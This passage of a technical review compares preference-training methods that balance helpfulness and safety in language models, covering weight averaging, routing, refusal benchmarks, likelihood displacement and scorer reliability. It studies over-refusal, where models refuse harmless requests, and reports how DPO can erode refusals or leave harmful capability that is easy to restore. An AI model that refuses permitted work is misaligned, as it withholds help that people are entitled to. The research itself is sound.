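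*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) had suggested a different cause, that the quality of the reward depends on how well the language model can generate answers. Razin and colleagues tested a related idea on the task of finding a route through a graph that visits every point once, where checking an answer is much easier than producing one. The implicit reward model distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time but never generated a correct route, so a model can judge answers well even if it generates them poorly.

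For PeCAN, sensitivity to wording is probably a modest problem during relabelling, because the models have already seen the answers being relabelled. It matters more when computing λ, which requires scoring newly sampled answers.

### Averaging the weights

Instead of combining probabilities, a developer can combine the networks' weights. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, fine-tune one copy of a model for each objective and then average the copies. For helpfulness and safety, the result is

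$$\theta = (1-w)\,\theta_H + w\,\theta_S$$

Changing $w$ takes no further training. The method is plausible for models that share a starting point, because if fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, log-probabilities change roughly in proportion to the change in weights. Adding two weight changes then approximately multiplies the corresponding probability ratios.

Rame and colleagues hypothesise that an averaged model scores at least as well on every objective as the same weighted average of its components' scores. This held in their experiments with LLaMA-7B on summarisation, question answering, film reviews and general assistance. On two summarisation datasets, averaging also gave about as good a trade-off curve as separate training runs on weighted rewards. But they used reinforcement learning, not DPO, and many of their pairs of reward models measured the same quality, so the objectives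 conflicted less than helpfulness and safety do on harmful prompts.

*PEO* (Liu, 2025) reports a test with DPO on BeaverTails pairs. The table gives Beaver scores on prompts from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, the only one of the five test sets where the single-objective models differ much in safety. In "agreeing pairs", the preferred answer is both more helpful and safer.

| Model | LLaMA-7B helpfulness | LLaMA-7B safety | Llama 3 8B helpfulness | Llama 3 8B safety |
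|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 0.44 | 7.60 | 1.01 | 7.52 |
| Helpfulness-only | 6.31 | 7.86 | 5.74 | 7.57 |
| Safety-only | 3.93 | 12.43 | 3.10 | 10.66 |
| DPO on agreeing pairs | 5.49 | 9.32 | 4.59 | 8.87 |
| Averaged weights | 4.11 | 9.55 | 4.22 | 8.70 |
| PEO | 13.59 | 12.67 | 14.58 | 11.44 |

On LLaMA-7B and Llama 3, averaging the two single-objective models gives less helpfulness than choosing between them at random, which would score about 5.4 and 4.8 respectively at the same safety scores. DPO on agreeing pairs almost exactly matches random choice. On Mistral-7B, the averaged model beat random choice by about half a point, so averaging can do better but doesn't always.

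PEO (post-training extrapolation optimisation) goes beyond averaging. Let $\Delta_H$ and $\Delta_S$ be the changes in weights that helpfulness-only and safety-only DPO make to the reference model. PEO starts from an average of the two models and adds further multiples of both changes:

$$\theta = (1-w)\,\theta_H + w\,\theta_S + \phi_H\,\Delta_H + \phi_S\,\Delta_S$$

For both models in the table, the best settings Liu found on a development set were $w = 1$, $\phi_S = 0.75$ and $\phi_H = 0.5$. With $w = 1$ there is no averaging, so the final model is the reference plus $1.75\,\Delta_S + 0.5\,\Delta_H$.

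The result is more than twice as helpful as the helpfulness-only model and slightly safer than the safety-only one. Liu suggests that extrapolation escapes poor local solutions. A simpler possibility is that the single-objective models' weights had not changed enough. By the approximation above, multiplying a weight change by 1.75 resembles dividing β by 1.75, and Liu's DPO training was light, with two epochs at a low learning rate. On Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B, helpfulness-only DPO even lowered the helpfulness score on these prompts. A fair baseline would scale up each single-objective weight change separately by a similar amount. The Beaver scorers that guided the search also produced the final scores, which favours settings that exploit their mistakes.

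One of Liu's examples does suggest a real change in behaviour. When asked how to hide a dead body, the helpfulness-only, safety-only and averaged models all gave advice, though the safety-only model's was vaguer. The PEO model recommended reporting the death to the authorities.

### Preference vectors

*Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* also adds weight changes, but obtains each one from two opposite models. Besides the usual single-objective models, the method trains an unhelpful model and a harmful one by swapping the preferred and rejected answers. Subtraction then gives one direction per objective:

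$$v_H=\theta_{\text{helpful}}-\theta_{\text{unhelpful}},\qquad v_S=\theta_{\text{harmless}}-\theta_{\text{harmful}}$$

The combined model is $\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}+\eta_H v_H+\eta_S v_S$. A developer can change $\eta_H$ and $\eta_S$ in seconds without retraining. The main experiments set both to 1. The table compares the combined model with adding only the changes from the helpful and harmless models, with the safe-first baseline, and with a newly trained Safe RLHF model.

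| Method | Llama 3.2 3B helpfulness | Llama 3.2 3B safety | Llama 3.1 8B helpfulness | Llama 3.1 8B safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-first DPO | 0.89 | −0.17 | 0.72 | −0.45 |
| Sum of helpful and harmless changes | 1.37 | 1.97 | 1.45 | 1.27 |
| Preference vectors | 1.39 | 3.59 | 2.00 | 3.25 |
| Safe RLHF | 0.94 | 5.04 | 1.58 | 5.44 |

Adding the changes from two ordinary single-objective models beats safe-first DPO on both safety and helpfulness. On the 3-billion-parameter model, adding the changes achieves 58% of Safe RLHF's safety gain over the reference model, and preference vectors achieve 80%. Both methods are more helpful than Safe RLHF. On the larger model, the four DPO runs took 4 hours, compared with 19 hours for Safe RLHF.

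Human raters ranked answers from four methods. Preference vectors had a win rate of 77.5% for helpfulness, compared with 31.8% for Safe RLHF. Safe RLHF did slightly better on harmlessness, with a win rate of 55.0% compared with 52.2% for preference vectors.

The weight changes of the opposite models and their usual counterparts had cosine similarities from −0.47 to −0.71. Exact mirror images would give −1, so the opposite models add something new. But subtracting them also makes the combined weight change longer, which might explain much of the improvement. If all four 8-billion-parameter models moved equally far from the reference, the reported similarities imply that the combined model moved about three times as far as any one of them. As with PEO, a comparison with the simple sum scaled up to the same length is missing.

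The similarity between the helpfulness and safety vectors was between 0.34 and 0.40, so the two directions partly agree. The way DPO uses the rankings may explain this. Early in training, let $A$ be the weight change from pairs on which the rankings agree and $C$ the change from conflicting pairs under the helpfulness ranking. The helpfulness-only model moves by about $A + C$ and the safety-only model by about $A - C$. The dot product of these changes is $\|A\|^2-\|C\|^2$, which is positive if the agreeing pairs move the model further than the conflicting pairs do. Adding the two changes gives $2A$, so to a first approximation, an equal mix of the two models learns only from the pairs on which the rankings agree. This is consistent with Liu's results, where averaging and DPO on agreeing pairs reached similar levels of safety.

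### MidPO: a router between two experts

A fixed mix uses the same proportions for every prompt. Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *MidPO*, let the proportions vary. They start from Alpaca-7B and train a safety expert and a helpfulness expert as small additions, $\Delta W_S$ and $\Delta W_H$, to one matrix in each layer of the network. For an input $e$ to a layer, the combined output is

$$o = W_0\,e + a_S(e)\,\Delta W_S\,e + a_H(e)\,\Delta W_H\,e$$

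where $W_0$ is the original matrix. The router is a small network that computes the weights $a_S$ and $a_H$, each between 0 and 1, separately for every token. The two weights need not add up to 1.

The experts differ from plain single-objective models because their DPO loss includes a margin. The margin equals the difference in Beaver scores on the same objective, or zero if those scores contradict the human ranking. Safety therefore counts twice in the ideal safety expert, once through the human ranking and once through the Beaver scores, which has much the same effect as halving β.

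Qi and colleagues freeze the experts and train the router by DPO on relabelled pairs. They keep the more helpful answer as the preferred one if the Beaver cost model classifies it as safe, and otherwise swap the two answers. An extra penalty pulls $a_S$ towards 0 and $a_H$ towards 1, so that the safety expert contributes only where the preference data favour it. The router has 722 million parameters, more than a tenth as many as the base model, and took about 8 hours to train, compared with 1 hour for each expert.

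The next table gives win rates against Alpaca-7B, as judged by GPT-4o. Each cell shows the safety win rate, then the helpfulness win rate. Do-Not-Answer is a set of questions that a model should decline, and the WildGuardMix prompts are the harmful part of a larger dataset.

| Test set | Safety-only | Helpfulness-only | Safe RLHF | MidPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 77.4% / 48.4% | 44.0% / 56.2% | 79.6% / 59.6% | 84.8% / 70.0% |
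| WildGuardMix | 64.8% / 42.5% | 33.5% / 43.9% | 67.6% / 52.7% | 79.9% / 56.1% |
| Do-Not-Answer | 72.5% / 52.7% | 55.4% / 58.6% | 76.0% / 51.6% | 77.8% / 59.6% |

MidPO is safer than the safety-only model and more helpful than the helpfulness-only model on all three sets, which choosing at random between the two models could not achieve. The Beaver scores show the same pattern, except that on WildGuardMix MidPO is about as helpful as the helpfulness-only model (56.3% against 56.0%). The safety-only baseline here differs slightly from the usual one because it was trained only on pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer, to match the safety expert.

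Qi and colleagues also report a human evaluation on 100 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts that favours MidPO over MODPO and Safe RLHF. Its six win rates are all within 0.1 percentage points of those reported with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge on WildGuardMix, even though the judges and prompts differed. One set was probably copied by mistake, so the human result is weak evidence.

### Does the trade-off come from treating every prompt alike?

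If combining the two single-objective models achieves most of a constrained method's gains, part of the apparent trade-off may come from applying one behaviour to every prompt. A model that declined harmful requests and answered the others fully could score well on both safety and helpfulness. The most direct test is a version of MidPO whose router works with plain DPO models instead of the enhanced experts. The table gives average Beaver scores.

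| Model | PKU-SafeRLHF safety | PKU-SafeRLHF helpfulness | Do-Not-Answer safety | Do-Not-Answer helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-only | 2.39 | −1.61 | 2.73 | −1.53 |
| Helpfulness-only | −1.52 | −0.82 | 0.38 | −0.99 |
| Even coin flip | 0.44 | −1.22 | 1.56 | −1.26 |
| Router with plain DPO models | 2.59 | −0.77 | 2.93 | −0.81 |
| Full MidPO | 3.96 | −0.28 | 3.98 | −0.38 |

A developer who chose only one of the two plain models would lose either 3.9 points of safety or 0.8 points of helpfulness on PKU-SafeRLHF. Combined with a router, the models match the safety of one and the helpfulness of the other, so most of the conflict between them is avoidable.

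Fixed proportions do much worse. When Qi and colleagues set both weights to 0.5 for every input, Beaver win rates on Do-Not-Answer fell from 88.7% to 69.5% for safety and from 70.3% to 56.7% for helpfulness. Picking between the two experts at random would give about 73% for safety at the same level of helpfulness. Half of each expert may be too little, since preference vectors did well by adding both changes in full.

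The results so far support varying the proportions by prompt, but most of the improvement could come from the relabelled pairs used to train the router, which the fixed mix never uses. A single DPO model trained on those pairs, with no experts and no router, reached 84.7% for safety and 67.5% for helpfulness. Routing adds only 4 and 3 percentage points to those scores. The single model can still behave differently on different prompts without a separate mechanism, because it learns from the labels when to favour safety.

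MidPO's router gives the safety expert more weight on unsafe questions and the helpfulness expert more weight on safe ones, but only PKU-SafeRLHF contains both kinds. Do-Not-Answer and the WildGuardMix selection consist entirely of unsafe requests, so sorting prompts into safe and unsafe cannot explain MidPO's lead there. On WildGuardMix, MidPO led the safety-only model by 15 percentage points on safety and the helpfulness-only model by 12 on helpfulness, as judged by GPT-4o. This combined lead is at least as large as the one on PKU-SafeRLHF. The improvement on these unsafe prompts must come from better answers to the same kind of request, such as a refusal that also offers useful advice.

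## Refusal tests: what safety-only training teaches a model to do

A model can raise its safety score on harmful prompts by declining them, by answering more vaguely, or by refusing nearly every request. The average score does not distinguish these behaviours, so researchers also count refusals. They need separate counts for harmful requests, which the model should refuse, and for harmless requests that resemble them, where refusing is a mistake (over-refusal).

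### Two refusal rates

A common test is XSTest, which has 250 harmless prompts with alarming wording or sensitive topics, such as how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned on fixed refusals refused 76.0% of the unsafe prompts and 9.2% of the harmless ones. The larger OR-Bench includes a hard subset of about a thousand harmless prompts and a separate set of toxic ones (*Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, 2026).

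Subtracting the second rate from the first gives Youden's J, which is zero for a model that refuses everything. *RefusalBench* (2026), which uses biology prompts, shows why both rates matter. The refusal rate on dual-use prompts, which could serve research or harm, did not change between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, but J fell by about 65% because the newer model refused more legitimate requests.

Refusal counts also don't show what a model does when it doesn't refuse. Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, had people check 300 answers from Arabic-capable models. Among the answers to harmful prompts, 44 were not effective refusals. Of these, 25 were harmful, 9 mixed a refusal with some of the requested content, 6 were confused or irrelevant, and 4 safely redirected the user. A lower refusal rate is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't measure how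 many answers are harmful.

### Why a safety ranking can reward refusal

Under PKU-SafeRLHF's strict definition of safety, refusing almost any prompt counts as safe. A good answer about medicine doses or lock repair carries a small risk, and annotators who judge safety alone give it no credit for being useful. Kim and Kumar point out in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) that many requests have both a harmful and a harmless reading. A model that avoids the harmful reading altogether may refuse even when a safe and useful answer exists.

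DPO can turn a slight preference for caution into frequent refusal. Suppose the reference model answers a harmless question 95% of the time and refuses 5% of the time, and annotators judge the refusal safer three times out of five, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. At β = 0.1, the ideal safety-only model multiplies the odds of refusing by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, and refuses 75% of the time. At β = 1, it would refuse 7% of the time.

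Refusal can also spread from harmful prompts to harmless ones. Zbib and colleagues showed this with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example answers. All of their examples were refusals. After ten steps of 32 examples each, Llama 3 refused 100% of harmless prompts, up from 10.4%. Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) took about 30 steps to pass 80%. Kim and Kumar include harmless prompts in their reinforcement learning to prevent this kind of collapse. DPO does not necessarily collapse in the same way, because it learns from the contrast between two answers and its loss includes the reference model. But PKU-SafeRLHF consists mostly of harmful requests, so safety-only training on it contains few examples of when not to refuse.

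### What DPO did to refusal rates

Zbib and colleagues also tested DPO, starting from models they had fine-tuned on a mix of helpful answers and refusals. They used 10,000 pairs in which a refusal was preferred to a harmful answer, and 10,000 pairs on harmless prompts in which a helpful answer was preferred to a refusal. The test set had 10,823 harmless and 1,254 harmful prompts.

| Model | Harmless refused, before DPO | Harmful refused, before DPO | Harmless refused, after DPO | Harmful refused, after DPO | Change in J (points) |
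|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 16.5% | 92.3% | 16.3% | 88.1% | −4.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 22.0% | 92.8% | 31.3% | 96.2% | −5.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 22.6% | 92.8% | 17.9% | 86.1% | −2.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 18.6% | 92.4% | 13.7% | 89.5% | +2.0 |

DPO made Llama refuse more of everything and the other three models refuse less. Only the larger Qwen model became better at telling harmful from harmless requests, if both kinds of mistake count equally.

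Penalising refusal in the harmless pairs had surprisingly little effect. In another version, these pairs compared two helpful answers, so they did not penalise refusal. With the same data order, the harmless refusal rates of ALLaM and the two Qwen models differed by at most one percentage point between the versions. Llama's was 3 points higher with the pairs that penalised refusal. One possible reason for the small effect is that the harmless training prompts came from a general collection, while over-refusal mostly affects prompts that sound dangerous. Llama was also unstable. When the pairs compared two helpful answers, one run refused 74.8% of harmless prompts and another refused 29.5%, although only the order of the training data differed.

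DPO on general preferences can weaken refusal. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) applied it to votes from Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two answers. Refusal of harmful prompts fell by 9.1 percentage points overall. It fell by 15.5 points on XSTest's unsafe prompts but only 1.6 on AdvBench, whose requests are more blatantly harmful. In a second model, which had been trained on safety data at the end of pretraining, refusal fell by 6.8 points overall. The votes are closer to a helpfulness ranking than to a safety ranking, though they don't reflect helpfulness alone.

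### The Hausa study

For *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) machine-translated 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF into Hausa, and people corrected 3,000 of the translations. The team fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) on the preferred answers, then applied DPO. They tested each model on 500 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, with Gemini as the judge. The last two columns use a scale from 0 to 1.

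| Model | False refusals | Helpfulness on harmless prompts | Language quality on harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 9.6% | 0.256 | 0.021 |
| SFT, corrected data | 40.5% | 0.180 | 0.238 |
| SFT, all data | 24.5% | 0.260 | 0.350 |
| SFT then DPO, corrected data | 11.0% | 0.255 | 0.023 |
| SFT then DPO, all data | 11.0% | 0.235 | 0.036 |

All five models scored 100% for refusing harmful prompts, so DPO appears to remove most of the over-refusal that fine-tuning introduced without making the models less safe. But 94–95% of the DPO models' answers to harmful prompts were of low language quality, and many may not have been refusals. The judge labelled answers "safe" or "unsafe", and Lemofouet and colleagues counted every safe answer as a refusal. When asked how to steal candles from a shop, one DPO model invented a history of the brand, which was harmless because it didn't answer the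 question.

The DPO models resemble the untuned model on every measure in the table. In one example, all three models answered a harmless Hausa question in Chinese. Lemofouet and colleagues attribute the poor language to DPO rewarding a preferred answer only relative to another, which gives no incentive for fluency. That would explain why the language got worse, but not why the models ended up so close to the untuned one. A failure to load the fine-tuned weights before DPO would produce the same pattern, so that possibility is worth ruling out.

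The false-refusal rates are also inconsistent with the helpfulness scores. For harmless prompts, a helpful answer scores 1, a partly helpful one 0.5 and a refusal 0. A model that refuses 11% of prompts should score at least 0.445 for helpfulness, even if all its other answers are only partly helpful. Both DPO models score far below this, and the other three models also fall below their own minimums, so the two sets of figures cannot both come from the judge's three labels as described. The study is good evidence that refusal rates can mislead when a model barely writes the language, but weak evidence that DPO makes refusal more precise.

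### Who writes the refusals

The wording of the preferred answer also matters. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of safety pairs for a chat model with 1.9 billion parameters. In both, the rejected answer came from the fine-tuned model. The preferred answer was either a refusal written by a person or one that the same model wrote when a system prompt told it to refuse. The human-written refusals inflated the refusal rate and made the model forget other abilities. The self-generated refusals avoided both problems.

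They attribute this to perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under a model. The human-written refusals were improbable under the fine-tuned model, so learning to produce them required a larger change. The report's example suggests a second cause. In the human-written reply to a question about how to create a computer virus, the assistant apologises and says that it cannot answer the question for now. The same sentence would fit any question, so a model that learns it from harmful prompts could easily repeat it on harmless ones. The report gives no refusal rates for either method, so the size of the effect is unknown.

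### Likelihood displacement

Safety-only DPO can also make a model refuse less, even when the developer wants to teach only refusal. The DPO loss depends on the gap between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected answers, so it can fall while both answers become less likely. Suppose a model gives one refusal 40% of the time, a second refusal 40%, and other answers 20%, and the training pair marks the first refusal as preferred and the second as rejected. If training lowers the probabilities of the two refusals to 20% and 1%, the loss at β = 0.1 drops from 0.69 to 0.55, but the other answers, which may include harmful ones, now make up 79%.

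In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement, in which the average log-probability of the preferred answers falls along with the loss. If every answer had its own adjustable score, this would not happen on a single pair, because each small DPO step would make the preferred answer more likely. But answers in a real network share parameters, so changing one answer's probability changes others.

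The effect is easiest to see with one-word answers. A language model represents the text so far as a vector and compares it with a vector for each possible next token. A DPO step moves the text's vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. If the two tokens are similar, the subtraction cancels most of what their vectors share, and the remaining direction may have little to do with the preferred meaning.

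A simplified example places words on a single scale of negation, with "Yes" at −1, "No" at 1 and "Never" at 2. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves it by 1 − 2 = −1. The score of "No" falls by 1 and the score of "Never" falls by 2, so the gap widens as intended, but the score of "Yes" rises by 1. Razin and colleagues observed this reversal when they trained OLMo-1B on one prompt at a time. The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" became much more likely. Displacement can also be harmless. When Llama 3 learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but most of the notable gains went to variants such as lower-case "yes".

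They then tested refusal directly, using unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench. Two models that already refused most of these prompts each generated two answers per prompt. If only one answer was a refusal, it was the preferred answer; otherwise, the preferred answer was the one a reward model scored higher. In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. Training only on pairs of refusals or only on pairs of non-refusals also lowered the refusal rate.

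For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the model's internal vectors. If $H^+$ is the sum of these vectors over the preferred answer's tokens and $H^-$ the sum over the rejected answer's, the score is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \|H^+\|^2$$

A higher CHES score predicts more displacement. On groups of 512 pairs from a general preference dataset, the rankings by CHES and by displacement matched exactly, while a measure based on shared wording did not predict displacement. A long rejected answer tends to raise the score, because the internal vectors nearly always point in broadly similar directions. Training a model to prefer a short refusal to a long harmful answer may therefore carry some risk of displacement too, even though the two answers have opposite meanings.

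Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, after adjusting for length, prevented the drop and raised refusal above its starting level. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more than that made refusal fall again. Adding to the loss an SFT term that directly rewards the preferred answer also prevented the drop but raised refusal less. Training on human-labelled answers from a range of models avoided displacement altogether. All the test prompts were unsafe, so these results don't show whether the remedies increased over-refusal.

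Like the Index model, Razin and colleagues' models wrote their own refusals, yet refusal collapsed in their case, so self-generated refusals are not enough to prevent a collapse. The Index pairs are more likely to contain a real contrast because the model wrote the preferred answer under an instruction to refuse and the rejected answer without it.

Later work has examined why DPO protects the preferred answer so little. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that driving the rejected answer's probability towards zero minimises the loss whatever happens to the preferred answer. Because the loss uses logarithms, cutting the rejected answer's probability to a tenth reduces the loss as much as raising the preferred answer's tenfold, but a preferred answer's probability can at most double if it is already 50%. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that the preferred answer can lose probability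 when the two answers are similar. In its experiment, the preferred answer's probability rose slightly and then fell, so a developer who checks only early training could miss the problem.

In the analysis in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a DPO step makes an answer more likely if its true chance of winning a comparison exceeds the chance that the current model implies. A stock refusal that recurs in the data, winning some comparisons and losing others to similar refusals, therefore gains little from training. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) aims to limit displacement by replacing the KL penalty in the objective with other measures of distance from the reference model.

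According to the review in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), several groups blame similar pairs but measure similarity differently. The review also notes that DPO tends to harm mathematics and reasoning, where few answers are correct, so displaced probability is likely to go to wrong ones. Harmful prompts pose a comparable problem for a model that already refuses, since much of what it could say instead is unsafe.

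### What DPO leaves in the network

Even when safety-only DPO works, the model may keep the ability to produce harmful text. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, trained GPT-2 medium to prefer non-toxic continuations of Wikipedia sentences to toxic ones. On prompts that provoke toxic text, its average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. But its weights hardly changed. Every parameter had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version, including the vectors that make toxic words more likely. DPO had shifted the model's internal activity so that it triggered those vectors less often. Lee and colleagues restored the toxic behaviour by making the vectors easier to trigger.

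Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, agree that the weight changes are small but dispute that a few toxic neurons explain the result. In four models, they set the 256 neurons most closely aligned with toxicity to their post-DPO activity levels, changing nothing else. This reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, but only 3% in Llama 3.1 and 2.5% in Gemma 2. Most of the effect came from small shifts across the whole network, with roughly half the neurons moving towards toxicity and slightly more moving away from it. When they set all the neurons that had moved away to their post-DPO levels, toxicity fell further than under DPO in GPT-2 and Mistral, and almost as far in Llama and Gemma.

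Both studies measure toxic continuations, not refusals, so they are indirect evidence about safety-only chat models. But they make it plausible that later training could quickly weaken refusal, as training on the Chatbot Arena votes did.

### When safety-only DPO over-refuses or under-refuses

Over-refusal is most likely when the preferred response in nearly every pair is a refusal and the rejected one complies, the refusals use stock wording, and the data contain few harmless requests that sound dangerous. Preference training can also correct over-refusal. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* describes a method called POROver, which trains very cautious models on preference pairs built from a stronger model's answers. Its developers report less over-refusal at a similar level of safety.

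Under-refusal is most likely when the two answers in a pair are of the same kind. The risk is greatest for a model that already refuses most harmful requests and generates its own training pairs, because many of those pairs will contain two refusals.

PKU-SafeRLHF has the opposite imbalance, since both answers are probably unsafe in most of its pairs. Safety-only training on this dataset should therefore do more to make a model's answers less harmful than to make it refuse. That fits the earlier examples in which safety-only models described money laundering or cyberbullying in vague terms. It also suggests that the baseline loses helpfulness through vague answers as well as refusals.

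SafeDPO drops pairs in which both answers are unsafe, which may reduce displacement as well as the learning of unwanted behaviour. But safety-only DPO produced nearly as large a share of safe answers without dropping any pairs, once a margin gave more weight to pairs that contrast a safe answer with an unsafe one. Pairs of similar answers therefore need not cause a collapse if the contrasting pairs have enough influence. The starting model also matters, since training on the same Arabic pairs made Llama more cautious and Qwen less cautious.

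## How far the comparisons can be trusted

When a paper plots a constrained method above both single-objective models, the method may balance safety and helpfulness better, or the gap may come from the scorer, the wording of a judge's instructions, or a baseline trained at an unsuitable β.

### Scorers that also label the training data

MoCAN and CAID train on labels from the same v1.0 Beaver models that score the finished models. The DPO baselines in the same plots train on human rankings, which differ from the Beaver labels on roughly a fifth of the pairs. On those pairs, MoCAN and CAID tend to learn to prefer the answer that the Beaver models score as better, while the baselines learn to prefer the other answer.

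Zhang and colleagues measured that disagreement on the training split, where the reward model matched 83.12% of the human labels and the cost model 77.80%. This split may overlap with the data used to train the two models. Dai and colleagues reported 78.13% for the v1.0 reward model and 74.47% for the cost model on held-out pairs.

That is probably close to the best any scorer could do. Dai and colleagues' crowdworkers agreed with each other 69.00% of the time on helpfulness. If each worker independently picks the truly better answer with probability $q$, two workers agree with probability $q^2+(1-q)^2$, which gives $q \approx 0.81$. Even a perfect scorer would match one worker's label only 81% of the time. The same calculation for safety gives 79%. The 83.12% on the training split is above this ceiling, which suggests that the reward model had memorised some labels. However, quality checks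 on the labels would raise the ceiling.

Random scoring errors largely cancel in an average over thousands of answers. Systematic errors are more serious, because a model trained on a scorer's labels can learn to produce whatever the scorer overrates. For example, *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) reports that the Safe RLHF cost model reacts to keywords more than to meaning, and heavily penalises answers that contain alarming terms whatever their context. A model trained on that scorer's labels would learn to avoid those terms, while a safety-only model trained on human rankings might lose points for using them in a sensible warning. The paper proposes a rival cost model and supports its criticism with selected examples, so it's unclear how often this happens.

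*Certifiable Safe RLHF* also objects that the cost model has to rank one of two harmless answers as less safe. Average safety can therefore rise because a model's harmless answers have become more cautious, even if its unsafe answers haven't changed. The share of answers with a cost of zero or less doesn't have this problem, and the scorers are also better at classifying answers as safe or unsafe than at ranking them by safety. In Dai and colleagues' tests, the v1.0 cost model classified 95.62% of answers correctly. The unified version classified 85.83% correctly, compared with 70.44% for ranking pairs by safety.

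Both v1.0 models do badly on unfamiliar material. On the hard chat comparisons in *RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, the reward model was right 28.7% of the time and the cost model 42.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. Dai and colleagues did not build them for such comparisons, but the result is a reason not to use them to score ordinary conversation. The best evidence for the scorers comes from Ji and colleagues, who tested reward and cost models on answers from several language models, including some unlike those in the training data. Cost scores agreed well with human safety grades, and a cost of zero matched the annotators' border between safe and unsafe answers. This supports the general approach more than the v1.0 models.

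Evidence for the constrained methods is stronger when it comes from a judge that played no part in training. MoCAN is also ahead of both baselines on win rates judged by GPT-4-turbo. But CAID used its GPT-4o-mini judge only to compare its multi-shot and one-shot versions, both of which learn from Beaver scores, so its comparison with the DPO baselines rests on Beaver scores alone.

Another solution is to keep the scorers out of training. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* learns directly from preference pairs, then scores the answers with the unified Beaver models and adds GPT-5.1 as a judge. For methods that need a scorer, researchers could train extra single-objective baselines on the scorer's labels, as Liu and colleagues did for helpfulness. Any remaining lead would then have to come from how the method combines the two objectives.

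### What the judges were asked

Huang and colleagues took their judge prompts from Wachi and colleagues. The safety prompt describes GPT-4-turbo as a judge of safety, but its instruction is to evaluate "the helpfulness and quality" of two answers. A second instruction is to give higher scores for following the user's instructions and for harmless information. A third, after a list of 14 kinds of harm, is that an answer with none of these problems should try to offer more helpful information. Zhang and colleagues corrected the first instruction to "safety" but kept the other two.

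Suppose a user asks how to pick a neighbour's lock. One model replies, "I can't help with that." Another declines and suggests calling the neighbour or a locksmith. The two answers are equally safe, but the second should score higher under the scoring prompt. The prompt also states that harmful answers should score below 5 out of 10, so helpful but dangerous answers should still lose. The overlap between safety and helpfulness therefore matters most when both answers are safe. It counts against a safety-only model that refuses curtly, and it means a constrained method can raise its safety score just by being more helpful.

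The two axes of MoCAN's judged plot also use different prompts. GPT-4-turbo judged safety on the Safe RLHF prompts and helpfulness on ordinary questions from AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions. A model that refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones can do well on both. In the Beaver plot, both scores come from the mostly harmful PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts, where refusing usually lowers the helpfulness score. The judged plot is arguably closer to what a developer wants to know, but it only partly confirms the Beaver result because it measures something different.

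*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) separates helpfulness from safety more carefully. The experiments use ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a model acts through simulated tools, such as a medical records system. ToolEmu's original helpfulness prompt in effect scored agents on whether they completed the task safely. Plaut deleted every reference to safety from the prompt and added nothing. An agent that completes a task recklessly can now score 3 out of 3 for helpfulness and 0 or 1 for safety, while one that refuses typically scores 0 for helpfulness and 3 for safety. An agent that gathers information before acting can score 3 on both.

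Across the trained models, gains in helpfulness went with losses in safety, and vice versa ($R^2 = 0.77$). The judge's definitions are unlikely to have created this trade-off, because Plaut found almost no correlation between the two scores on the training data ($R^2 = 0.01$).

Checking the correlation is worthwhile even when the judging prompt looks neutral, because the judge's own values may affect its ratings. This probably happened when GPT-4 rated Kim and colleagues' safety-only model as the more helpful one. Their remedy is to compare helpfulness only where both answers are safe, but this leaves out the prompts where the models differ most.

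Judged comparisons also tend to be small. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* warns that the v1.0 Beaver models may score inaccurately because of the data distribution, and uses GPT-4 on 100 prompts as a cross-check. Zhang and colleagues' AdvBench test also has 100 prompts. With 100 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues also don't count ties as wins, so a model can have a win rate below 50% and still win more often than it loses.

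### One β per baseline

Most papers show each single-objective model as one point, but its position depends on β. In the earlier example with four answers, the ideal safety-only model scores −0.68 for helpfulness and 1.08 for safety at β = 2, −1.15 and 1.59 at β = 1, and −1.64 and 1.87 at β = 0.5. A paper could report any of these points as its safety-only baseline.

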